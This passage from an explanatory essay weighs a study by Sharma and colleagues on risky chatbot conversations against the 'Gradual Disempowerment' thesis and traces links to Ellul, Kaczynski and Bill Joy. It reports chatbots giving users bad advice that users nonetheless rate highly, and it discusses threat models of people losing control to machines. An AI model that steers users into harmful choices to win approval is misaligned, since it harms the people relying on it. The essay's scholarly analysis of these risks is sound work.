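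Two findings fit the worry about consent. Users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to others, and among the conversations users rated, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why it rose, and a change in who sends ratings could explain it. The AI's risk classification is also fairly rough. It was within one level of the human classification more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and calling a mild case moderate would still count as within one level.

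The study is weaker evidence for gradual disempowerment than its title suggests. A person who sends a bad message on a chatbot's advice has not lost influence over the state, and people already got bad advice from friends and horoscopes. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, say the two may be linked because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even when the people in those teams no longer act on their own values. The study doesn't test this. The researchers also agree with Illich's critics that losing a skill doesn't always matter, and give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars and uses GPS.

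### Influence or resemblance?

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites none of the four critics. It does cite McLuhan, who influenced Postman, and Dafoe's essay on technological determinism, which defends a version of the view Ellul is best known for. The main text of Jedlička's critique cites Dafoe and Winner, but none of the four. Ellul could have influenced the 2025 paper without being cited, but the economics, political science and theory of cultural evolution it openly draws on are enough to explain its argument.

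Ellul's influence is better documented through Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995 and drew heavily on *The Technological Society* in his manifesto. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the manifesto in a 1999 book. There the computer scientist Bill Joy found a passage about people drifting into such dependence on machines that they would have to accept the machines' decisions, and he reprinted it in his widely read essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000).

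Joy's essay helped make the dangers of advanced technology a respectable subject among engineers, so Ellul may have had some indirect influence on the people who later worried about AI. But the evidence suggests that the specific argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* resembles Ellul's without deriving from it. This makes the agreement somewhat more interesting, because economists and AI researchers seem to have reached the idea of people as a "source of error" on their own. The agreement is only partly independent confirmation, since both sides were generalising from the same two centuries of factories replacing workers.
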